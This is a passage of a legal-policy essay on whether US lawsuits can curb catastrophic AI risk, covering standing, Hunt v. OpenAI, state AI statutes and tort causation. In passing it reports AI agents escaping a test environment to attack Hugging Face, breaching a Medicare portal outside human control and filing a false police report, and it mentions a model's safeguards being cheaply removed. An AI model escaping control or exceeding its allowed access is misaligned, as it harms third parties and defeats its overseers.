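# Legal objections to using lawsuits to prevent AI catastrophe

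## What such a lawsuit asks for, and the case for regulating instead

In the United States, a person who believes that someone has wronged them can ask a civil court for a remedy. Some people now want to use such lawsuits to slow or halt the work of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They hope to prevent catastrophes such as a pandemic that a terrorist plans with a model's help, or an AI system escaping its developer's control. Many lawyers doubt that courts can do this. In September 2026, the legal news service Law360 ran the headline "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say."

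A plaintiff, the person who sues, can ask for damages, which are money for a harm that has already happened, or for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. In April 2026 seven families of victims of a mass shooting in Canada sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as Field reported in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous and that the company chose not to warn the police about the shooter's violent conversations with it. A plaintiff can seek an injunction before any harm occurs, and a preliminary injunction applies until the court decides the case. Hunt, a resident of Hawaii, sought an early order of this general kind when he asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show that they were safe, as he explained in Scientific American's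 *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

Most such suits rest on tort, the law of civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue. Its broadest branch is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable injury to others. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is also the only branch that clearly applies to AI developers today. Under strict liability, people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* for extending that rule to frontier AI. Public nuisance covers unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, such as health or safety, and public officials bring many of the cases.

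Tort and public nuisance are mainly state law, which federal courts also apply, usually when the parties come from different states. But the Constitution lets federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a personal stake in the dispute, a requirement called standing. State courts follow their own rules on who may sue, so the choice of court can determine whether a judge ever considers the danger.

Three questions then arise in order.

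- **Who may sue?** In federal court the plaintiff must show an injury in fact, meaning a harm that is concrete, personal, and actual or imminent. The Supreme Court's decision in Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013) makes imminence hard to prove.
- **What caused the harm?** Proximate cause limits liability to harms closely enough connected to the defendant's conduct. A superseding cause, often another person's crime, can break the connection.
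- **What can the court order?** Damages are worth no more than the defendant's assets and insurance. An injunction against AI development would have to stop work that no statute forbids.

The Canadian families can easily show an injury to support a claim for damages, but their suit comes too late to prevent it. Someone seeking an injunction to prevent a catastrophe may sue early enough, but has no injury yet to show the judge.

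Skeptics argue that these suits fail under existing law and that even successful ones are a poor tool against risks to a whole society. A legislature could answer the first objection by giving citizens a right to sue, but the second would remain because the courts would be just as slow and a catastrophe just as hard to undo.

### Regulating the technology itself

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) set out the policy claim at length. They use "systemic regulation" to mean rules for AI as a technology, from the research stage onward, rather than only for particular uses such as lending or hiring. Part of their case is that one approval process is more efficient than a separate statute for every harm and may catch harms that nobody foresaw.

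Their other arguments bear more directly on lawsuits. They argue that many of the risks are inherent in the technology. In their view, a highly capable, autonomous system is dangerous wherever it runs because it is powerful, unpredictable and hard to understand, so a regulator should ask whether it can operate safely at all, not just whether it has hurt someone. In one of their examples, a coding error at OpenAI flipped the sign of a training objective, and a language model learned to produce whatever human raters liked least, which turned out to be sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Arbel and colleagues would treat the episode as a major accident, but nobody could have sued over it because it injured no one.

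Release is also hard to reverse. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and the copies are hard to trace. Users downloaded the language model BERT 38 million times in February 2024. The article opens with an experiment in which researchers asked a Meta model, which had cost an estimated $5 million to train, how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then removed its safeguards with about $200 of further training, and the new version gave step-by-step advice. A court order against Meta at that point would not have removed the copies already on other people's computers.

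Arbel and colleagues also use a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis weighs each outcome by its probability, but nobody has reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe. The maximin rule doesn't need them, because it favors the policy whose worst plausible outcome is least bad. If unregulated development could end in human extinction, while regulated development could at worst mean forgoing a great deal of wealth and medical progress, maximin favors regulation, no matter how likely those benefits are.

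Critics object that such a rule gives up enormous gains. Arbel and colleagues reply that many of the gains come with harms, that people will keep innovating without super-capable AI, and that avoiding a serious risk of extinction is a moral duty. They also say that a government could relax its rules if it needed AI against an asteroid or a pandemic. That last reply is the weakest, because rules that slow the technology might leave too little time to develop it once the threat appeared. They address this problem only in a footnote, where they answer that it cannot justify having no regulation at all.

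Maximin favors stopping a danger early, which an injunction can in principle do as well as an agency can, so maximin alone doesn't favor agencies over courts. Arbel and colleagues' case for agencies over courts rests on a much shorter passage about ex post enforcement, meaning action by the government or private plaintiffs after a violation or a harm. They call such enforcement "insufficient on its own" and give four reasons. Courts will probably have too much work and too few resources. Victims will often struggle to identify an AI harm or trace it to a particular wrongdoer. Even when they succeed, enforcement may be slow. And the penalties may be too small to deter.

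The four reasons get one clause each and share a single citation, to an article by Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale that itself proposes licensing. They are plausible, but they are predictions rather than findings. They also apply better to suits for damages than to suits for injunctions. Crowded courts hamper both, but the size of penalties matters much less to a plaintiff who wants an order rather than money, and preliminary injunctions exist because trials are slow. Concern about judges' competence applies more strongly to injunctions. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, judges without deep technical expertise could make pivotal decisions that shape AI development in unintended ways.

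Arbel and two colleagues support tort suits and give courts "an important role" alongside regulators. Lawsuits compensate people for physical injuries, invasions of privacy, fraud and much else. They also serve as an early warning, because filing a suit usually brings a problem to public notice faster than lobbying does, and they give developers a reason to test their systems before rushing them to market. Arbel and colleagues want injured people to have a clear path to sue. Their one caution is that court filings could reveal too much about how to build powerful models, so they think judges should sometimes review such material in private.

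The article does not analyze standing or address whether a court could order a company to stop developing a model, so it does not support the view that courts lack that power. But it leaves a gap in the early-warning argument. A suit over a chatbot that harmed one user may protect the next million users, but if no smaller accidents come before a catastrophe, nobody has a case to file in time.

### How liability can discourage the search for risks

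Ramakrishnan goes further and argues that liability can discourage companies from testing their products for dangers. Testing creates a record that may help show the company took care, but plaintiffs' lawyers can also use it to prove that the product causes harm and that the company knew. Proof that the company knew can lead to punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. A self-interested company may therefore prefer not to test. Makers of toxic substances have long had the same incentive, but the Environmental Protection Agency can require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI development.

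The problem is worse for AI because developers employ most of the leading technical experts, and some of the gravest risks, such as systems that subvert human control or help make biological weapons, are still poorly understood. Society therefore relies on the companies to discover and disclose facts that could expose them to ruinous liability. Ramakrishnan thinks gathering this evidence is plausibly the most urgent task in governing frontier AI, and that tort law in some ways hinders it.

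Ramakrishnan's example is the choice of how to release a model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can log what users do with it, but one that publishes the weights cannot, so the victims of a cyberattack will struggle to prove which model the attacker used. The need to prove causation therefore gives developers an incentive to choose the riskier release. He does not think strict liability would fix this. Under negligence, a company that chooses the riskier release without good reason is at least more likely to be found careless, and strict liability would remove that deterrent.

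He does not measure the effect. He argues from incentives and from experience with other dangerous products, and some of his evidence counts against his argument. Private lawsuits have helped bring about automobile recalls. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, has accused OpenAI of rushing that chatbot to market over the objections of safety staff, and litigation can expose that kind of internal conduct.

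Most of Ramakrishnan's article defends negligence as the best liability rule for frontier AI, and in 2024 he published a Wall Street Journal essay headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI." He thought then that direct regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that they are emerging. Legislatures could add penalties for companies that fail to investigate or disclose harms, or make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if they had hired no outside evaluators. He doubts these changes would be enough, because any exposure to liability gives a company some reason not to investigate. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent parties the power to check that they do so before harm occurs.

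### What the states have enacted

Arbel and colleagues had a stronger measure in mind, a license that a firm would need from a regulator before it developed a new AI system or put one to a new use. The firm might have to justify the system's safety, accuracy and resilience, and the regulator would oversee its design, training runs, testing and release. States have since passed many AI laws, almost 150 in 2025 according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). But the laws that California and New York have passed for frontier developers rely on disclosure and incident reports.

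California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. No official has to approve the framework or the model, and a developer can publish its risk assessment on the day it releases the model.

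Only the state Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to them. The maximum was $10 million before the bill was amended, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The worry about weak penalties therefore applies to this statute as much as to lawsuits.

The reporting duty is also narrow. SB 53 lists loss of control as a reportable incident only where it causes death or bodily injury, so an escape that damages only computers would have to fit another of the statute's categories. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes an escape in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

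New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires a transparency report before or at the release of a new frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which they must renew at least every two years. This requirement resembles a license, but it is a form of registration in which the developer files information and pays its share of the costs without having to prove that the model is safe.

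Outside audits would address part of Ramakrishnan's complaint, because someone other than the company would examine the evidence. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using third-party assessors and to report how much those assessors were involved, but it does not require an audit.

None of this displaces tort law. SB 53 preserves existing rights and remedies, and the legislatures of California and New York both declared that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care," a term from negligence law. A plaintiff might use a company's breach of its own published framework as evidence of carelessness. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives ordinary citizens a right to sue over dangerous development. In New York, enforcement belongs to the Attorney General, according to the National Law Review.

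An adequate federal regime would probably need an act of Congress, according to an article in Lawfare that turns to tort law partly for that reason. The White House has meanwhile issued an executive order that seeks to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and reduced broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The best reply to those who would regulate instead is therefore that they are comparing lawsuits with a licensing system that does not exist. A person who wants a dangerous model stopped today has no licensing agency to petition.

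## Whether the plaintiff may sue

Before a federal judge considers whether a model is dangerous, the plaintiff must establish standing. The plaintiff must show an injury in fact, that the injury is fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct, and that the requested order is likely to remedy it, a requirement called redressability. Federal courts presume they have no power over a case, so the plaintiff has to show all three. The rule comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal judges to actual "cases" and "controversies." The rule is meant partly to keep judges from taking over decisions that belong to Congress and the president.

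### Clapper and the chain of contingencies

The main precedent against suing over a future catastrophe is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), a case about wiretapping. In 2008 Congress let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without showing probable cause to believe that each target was a foreign power or its agent. On the day the law was enacted, a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organizations sued for an injunction against the surveillance. Their work involved calls and emails to people the government was likely to watch, such as relatives of detainees at Guantánamo Bay.

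The Court ruled by five votes to four that the plaintiffs had no standing. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending," and rejected the appeals court's test, an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception, as too weak. Before the plaintiffs could be harmed, he wrote, five things had to happen: the government had to target one of their foreign contacts, it had to use the new law rather than its other surveillance powers, a special court had to approve the procedures, the interception had to succeed, and a plaintiff had to be a party to the intercepted communication. The majority was especially reluctant to guess how independent officials and judges would use their discretion.

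The plaintiffs also argued that the risk was already costing them money, because they sometimes had to travel to speak with people in person. The majority refused to count those costs, reasoning that people cannot "manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending. Otherwise they could sue "for the price of a plane ticket," a phrase Alito took from a lower-court judge. On the same reasoning, someone who built a shelter for fear of AI could not sue a developer for the cost of building it. The majority added that even if nobody else could challenge the law, that would not be a reason to let these plaintiffs challenge it.

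The majority conceded in a footnote that its cases do not always require literal certainty and that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm. It did not explain when this lower standard applies, but held that these plaintiffs failed to meet it anyway. One case it cited was Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms (2010), in which growers of conventional alfalfa challenged the deregulation of a genetically engineered variety. Farmers were already planting the engineered seed in all the major seed-producing areas, and the bees that pollinate alfalfa range at least two to ten miles. The growers could therefore support their fear of contamination with evidence, without guessing what an official might decide.

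Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought interception very likely. The government had a strong motive and the capacity to listen, and it had already intercepted some 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving one plaintiff's client. In 2011 the special court approved 1,674 of the 1,676 surveillance applications before it, and the government withdrew the other two. Breyer asked whether a court would really turn away homeowners threatened by an unlawful dam because the risk of flooding was 60 percent rather than 90. The dissent is not binding, but it cites many decisions in which federal courts heard suits over harms that were only probable.

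### A comparable chain for AI

Suppose a plaintiff fears that a terrorist will use AI to start a pandemic, and sues one developer to stop it from training its next model. For the plaintiff to be hurt, roughly the following would have to happen:

1. The developer trains a model that can give a terrorist decisive help.
2. The model's safeguards fail, or somebody removes them.
3. A terrorist chooses to use that model.
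4. The terrorist produces and releases a pathogen, and nobody contains it in time.
5. The pandemic injures the plaintiff.

A judge might accept the first two steps because developers announce their plans for stronger models and researchers have already stripped a Meta model of its safeguards for about $200. The terrorist's choice is much harder to prove. In its footnote on "substantial risk," the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let plaintiffs rely on guesses about what people outside the lawsuit will freely choose to do. The terrorist might also use a competitor's model or none at all, much as the government in Clapper might have used a different surveillance power, so the plaintiff would struggle to trace the injury to this developer. The plaintiff would also have to guess whether the attack would succeed.

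The plaintiff has a better case if the danger is that an AI system will escape its developer's control, because the danger then comes from the defendant's own product and doesn't depend on a terrorist's decision. But the plaintiff would still have to show that the system would escape, that the developer would fail to stop it, and that it would then find a way to kill people on a large scale. A court would probably call the last point speculative, since no AI system has done it.

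One of the uncertainties in Clapper was whether a particular lawyer would be on an intercepted call. A claim based on extinction avoids that uncertainty, because extinction would kill every plaintiff. But federal law also requires an injury to affect the plaintiff "in a personal and individual way," and a judge may decide that a fear everybody shares should be addressed through elections.

That objection is weaker than it sounds, because a death is no less personal when other people die too. Breyer's dissent describes Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group (1978), in which people living near a proposed nuclear plant had standing to challenge a limit on liability for nuclear accidents, although a whole neighborhood shared the danger. But their standing rested partly on the radiation the plant would emit in ordinary operation, so they did not have to prove that an accident was coming.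 A person who fears only a future AI catastrophe has no such everyday exposure.

### Hunt v. OpenAI

The most direct test so far is *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer representing himself, asked the court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii. He brought five claims under state law, including public nuisance and defective design. In September 2025 the judge dismissed the case for lack of standing.

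Because the case was at its earliest stage, the judge assumed that Hunt's factual allegations were true, but they failed because they were worded as possibilities. The judge quoted several and italicized the uncertain words: professional jobs "could" face disruption, AI systems "may" misappropriate Hawaiian cultural knowledge, and they have "the potential" to worsen inequality. The judge held that such harms were too speculative under Clapper and too general to be concrete. Hunt had also not shown that the harms would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii.

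Hunt argued that his expertise in AI safety and his years of advocacy gave him a personal stake. The judge found no federal case that supported this and several that contradicted it, including a 1988 decision that a man's "alleged 'computer expertise'" was irrelevant to standing. Expertise may make someone a good witness, but it doesn't show that the danger will reach them. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that doctors who opposed the approval of an abortion drug lacked standing, and said that the standing requirement keeps federal courts from serving the "value interests of concerned bystanders." The Hawaii judge put Hunt's concerns in that category.

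Hunt also failed on redressability. OpenAI argued that even if it left Hawaii, other companies with comparable systems would stay. Hunt replied that OpenAI dominated the market. He also relied on Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), in which a state had standing to challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, although nobody knew how much regulation would reduce global warming. The judge answered that Congress had authorized that type of challenge. A plaintiff whom Congress has given a procedural right does not have to meet all the normal standards for redressability and immediacy, and Hunt had no such right.

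The ruling is an imperfect guide to a suit about extinction. Hunt's complaint described warnings from AI experts and industry leaders about extreme risks, but the harms the judge quoted were mostly economic and cultural, such as lost jobs, a disrupted tourism industry and new pressures on the Hawaiian language. The judge did not address how likely or imminent a catastrophe was. But the reasoning on redressability would apply equally to a catastrophe, because a competitor's model could also cause one.

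The judge thought that Hunt could "conceivably" describe a sufficient injury and let him rewrite the complaint. Hunt could not revive one claim, based on the state's duty to protect natural resources, because that duty does not bind a private company. He filed a new version and asked again for an immediate order. On October 9, 2025, the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). OpenAI repeated that the harms were only potential and that an order against one company would not cure them, according to Mealey's in *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). It is unclear how the judge ruled on the new complaint.

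OpenAI also argued that regulating AI is a "political question," meaning one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. The September ruling left that argument undecided. Hunt wrote in Scientific American that he was not comfortable leaving such decisions to a president and a Congress that had done nothing to regulate AI. That may be a good reason to want a court's help, but under Clapper a plaintiff does not gain standing just because no other route is available.

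In Cousart v. OpenAI (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed a complaint that raised AI's risks to humanity along with policy grievances. The judge accepted that AI might raise "grave concerns for society" but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting."

### How much risk is enough

Clapper alarmed environmental lawyers, who often sue over small risks. Legal Planet's *Did the Supreme Court Just Shut the Courthouse Door on Environmental Plaintiffs* (2013) gave the example of a chemical that raises a person's chance of cancer from one in a million to one in 10,000. The chemical increases the risk a hundredfold, but the cancer is still far from "certainly impending."

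Federal courts had nevertheless heard cases of this kind. In NRDC v. EPA (2006), which Breyer cites, a federal appeals court based standing on an increased lifetime risk of skin cancer after the government loosened its rules on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Other courts based standing on an increased risk of wildfire or the risk from a defective medical implant. A plaintiff might argue that a small chance of extinction should therefore be enough. One answer is that scientists can estimate cancer risks from past exposures and illnesses, while nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. A judge who accepted an unsupported estimate of a very large harm would also have trouble turning away other plaintiffs who offered one.

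The law review article *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* argues that Article III sets no minimum probability of injury, and that the probability depends on how the court describes the injury. If the law treats wrongful exposure to a risk of identity theft as a harm in itself, someone whose data a company has leaked has already been injured, even if the theft never happens. The article says judges should decide which injuries count by looking to the law under which the plaintiff sues. It would limit *Clapper* to cases where it is hard to tell whether the challenged policy has affected the plaintiffs at all.

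On that view, Clapper fits AI poorly, because everyone is exposed to a danger that could kill everyone, and the uncertainty is whether the harm will follow. The majority in Clapper also said that it is "especially rigorous" about standing when a suit asks it to strike down an act of Congress or the president, and that it has often denied standing in cases about intelligence gathering. A tort suit against a company involves neither, which also favors the plaintiff. The Hawaii judge nonetheless applied Clapper to OpenAI without discussing this difference. Looking to the underlying law may not help much, because negligence generally requires an actual injury and not just exposure to a risk. Federal appeals courts have ruled both ways in suits over dangerous products. *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* cites a 2014 decision that denied standing because the danger might never materialize, and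 a 2011 decision that allowed a suit over a toy that could injure children.

Plaintiffs can now quote AI developers on the danger. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed in California that November, cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25 percent chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly." That is 2,500 times the cancer risk in Legal Planet's example. A company would find it awkward to tell a judge that its own leader's fear is fanciful. But Amodei's estimate was a personal one about AI as a whole, with no date attached. It is evidence that the danger is substantial, but weak evidence that the danger is imminent or that one company's next model would cause it.

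The incidents of 2026 are more useful because they replace some of the predictions with events. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days in July. It also alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs also allege that other agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A judge no longer has to speculate whether agents can escape from a test environment or whether a developer might fail to notice. Breyer, too, relied partly on past behavior when he predicted that the government would intercept the plaintiffs' calls.

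The incidents do not establish that an escape will lead to mass death or injure a particular plaintiff. Even Hugging Face, which clearly suffered an injury, might not have standing to seek an injunction in federal court. In City of Los Angeles v. Lyons (1983), the Supreme Court held that a victim of police abuse could not seek an injunction because he had not shown that the police were likely to abuse him again. If agents have attacked a company's systems several times, the company could meet that test more easily. An order for better containment would at least address its injury, but its case would be much narrower than one about human extinction.

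OpenAI publicly responded to the Attorney General that the case targets a problem "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If that is true, it helps plaintiffs because further incidents are more likely, but it also hurts them because stopping OpenAI alone would leave the same danger in place at its competitors.

### Going to state court

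Article III binds only federal courts. Hunt told the judge that Hawaii's Supreme Court treats technical expertise and long involvement in a public issue as enough for standing. The judge did not say whether Hunt was right about Hawaii law, because Hunt had chosen to sue in federal court, where every plaintiff has to meet the stricter federal test.

The nonprofits behind the November 2026 complaint sued in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets courts enjoin unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. Suing five developers at once partly answers the argument that defeated Hunt on redressability, but an order against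 these American companies would still leave their foreign competitors free to continue.

The UCL has its own standing rule. Since California's voters narrowed the statute in 2004, a private plaintiff must have suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property because of the challenged practice. For someone who fears dying in a catastrophe, this can be harder to satisfy than Article III, because even an imminent threat to life is not a loss of money or property. A customer who paid for a product because of a false promise about safety would have a better claim, though for a much smaller wrong.

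Nonprofits commonly try to meet the rule by pointing to staff time and money they diverted from other work to deal with the practice. This looks a lot like the spending that the majority in Clapper refused to count. But Clapper interprets the federal Constitution, and California's courts can read their own statute more generously. The courts still have a reason for caution, because advocacy groups exist to spend money on their causes, and counting all such spending would let almost any group sue over almost anything. A group has a better argument if it spent the money on its ordinary mission, before it planned a lawsuit, and because the practice forced it to.

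The Attorney General avoids this problem because the UCL lets public prosecutors sue on behalf of the people of California without having lost anything themselves. His suit against OpenAI, filed in the same court on November 16, 2026, brings claims under the UCL and for public nuisance over an attack that has already happened. A public interest law nonprofit has brought a separate case in state court over the same attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If the nonprofit relies on the UCL, it will have to show a loss of its own because it is a private plaintiff.

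Defendants sued in state court can try to move the case to federal court, which is called removal. Removal generally requires either a claim that arises under federal law or a dispute between citizens of different states. The UCL is state law, and a company sued in its home state ordinarily cannot remove a case just because the plaintiff is from elsewhere. Removal is therefore difficult for developers based in California unless they can persuade a judge that the case depends on federal law.

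If removal succeeds, Article III applies, and so does Clapper. But a federal court that finds no standing in a removed case must normally return it to the state court instead of dismissing it. A developer that removes the case and then proves that the plaintiffs lack federal standing therefore gains some delay but still faces the same claims in state court.

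## Whether damages can deter

A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to slow down even if no judge orders it to. Suits for damages also avoid most problems with standing. But the plaintiff must connect the injury to the developer, and the developer must be able to pay. Skeptics doubt that either condition will be met in the cases that matter most.

### An attack through a hosted model

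Courts divide causation into two questions. The first is factual cause, which is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that California's courts instead ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The second question is proximate cause, which depends mostly on whether the defendant could have foreseen this kind of harm.

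Suppose a developer runs an AI model on its own servers. A criminal uses the model to write a program that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The patient's family sues the developer for negligence.

The family first has to discover that the attacker used AI, which may not be easy. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a victim who may never learn that a thief used AI to steal their bank password. If investigators trace the attack to the developer's service, its logs may show what the attacker asked for and what the model supplied. The family must then show that the attacker would have failed without this model, rather than turned to a competitor's.

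The family must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the death. If the developer skipped a round of safety tests, the family has to show that the tests would have revealed the danger and led to a safeguard that would have stopped the attacker. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that AI models are too opaque for plaintiffs to prove this, and that developers should therefore face strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proof when the ordinary rules would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs, as they did for people with cancers caused by asbestos. In Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. Abraham and Sharkey are also optimistic, arguing in *Untangling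 AI Liability* that a court can judge whether a company's conduct or design was reasonable without knowing how the system reached its output.

The developer's remaining argument is that the attacker's crime is a superseding cause. The modern trend, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, is that a third party's misuse cuts off liability only if the defendant could not foresee it. Developers have made it hard to argue that they could not foresee misuse. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors that bad actors might use AI models to build deadly weapons, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Ramakrishnan also cites the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which a crime does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what makes the defendant's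 conduct careless. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that an organization that kept anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

Even if the crime was foreseeable, the family can still lose, because a judge may rule that the developer owed them no duty of care. Courts have protected gun makers this way, partly because they thought liability would be bad for society or hard to administer. States have disagreed about guns, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect them to disagree about AI.

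Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse, but he also worries about extending liability too far. A model that teaches programming exceptionally well will teach some thieves to break into crypto wallets, and he doubts that any court would hold the developer liable for that alone. He thinks judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early. The family's prospects therefore depend on how specific the danger was. A developer that ignored evidence that its model could attack hospitals faces a much greater risk of liability than one whose model is merely good at writing code.

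### The same attack through an open-weight model

Now suppose the developer published the model's weights. A stranger removed the safeguards and posted the altered version, which the attacker downloaded and ran at home. The developer would then have no logs of the attacker's use, so the family may need the attacker's computer or a confession to prove which model was involved.

It is also harder to say what the developer did wrong. The family could complain that the safeguards were too easy to remove, but Ramakrishnan writes that research into tamper-proof safeguards has not yet succeeded, so better ones might have failed too. A stronger argument is that the developer should not have released the weights at all. The developer would answer that open release lets outside researchers study the model and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. A jury would have to weigh those benefits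 against the danger.

Some precedents favor the developer when other people's choices come between its work and the injury. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university takes a developer's model weights and carelessly retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases. A misdiagnosed patient might sue the university, but Ramakrishnan doubts that a court would hold the original developer liable unless that developer had reason to distrust the university. California's Supreme Court has likewise protected the maker of a non-defective component that another company built into a dangerous product.

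The stranger in the hospital case is different, because a developer that publishes weights knows somebody will probably strip the safeguards. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of its Llama 4 model. But he says it is "just not plausible" to hold Meta liable if Chinese developers learned from Llama 4, their progress pushed OpenAI to take less care, and OpenAI's next system hurt someone. Liability therefore doesn't cover one of the main fears about AI, that each company's progress makes the others more reckless.

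### Suits over chatbots

The first major tests have involved people who harmed themselves or others after talking to a chatbot. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a Florida family sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot, along with Google, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case and held that the chatbot was a product, so the family could bring product liability claims as well as negligence claims. The companies settled in January 2026, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, before any jury decided whether the chatbot caused the boy's death. The settlement also ended four related cases.

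Other families have sued OpenAI. In the case over Adam Raine's suicide, the company has alleged that he already had a mental illness, which is an argument about factual cause. It also says it tested the chatbot thoroughly. A second suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, and the plaintiffs say ChatGPT encouraged him. That case is closer to the hospital attack because a user committed a crime against someone else. Ayanian expects the negligence claims to depend on causation and on the facts of each case.

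These plaintiffs can quote the conversations and show a jury the messages that they say encouraged the user. Victims of a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic may lack such evidence. Even if these plaintiffs win, their cases may not help a plaintiff who cannot show which model an attacker used.

### When an agent acts alone

If an AI agent does the damage by itself, there is no user's crime to break the chain of causation. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs say that the agent was acting without human control. A California statute bars defendants from answering such a claim with the defense that the AI system acted autonomously.

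A developer could still argue that nobody can predict or prevent everything an agent might do. Weil thinks this is a serious gap in negligence law, because a court could not name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the system can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company violates its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's behavior unpredictable. Anthropic would have particular trouble using that defense because, as Ortutay reported, it has told investors that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention."

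The Medicare breach, whose direct effects Australia's prime minister called minor, raises another difficulty. American negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and property damage, and it covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If an agent reads private records but damages nothing, the people in those records may have no negligence claim, even if the cause is clear. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

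### Harms larger than the company

Even if plaintiffs could always prove causation, a company cannot pay more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which Ramakrishnan cites, Steven Shavell explains that a judgment-proof defendant, one whose assets and insurance are too small to pay for the harm it causes, has too little reason to prevent that harm.

Suppose a $20 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Multiplying the reduction in risk by the loss gives the expected saving:

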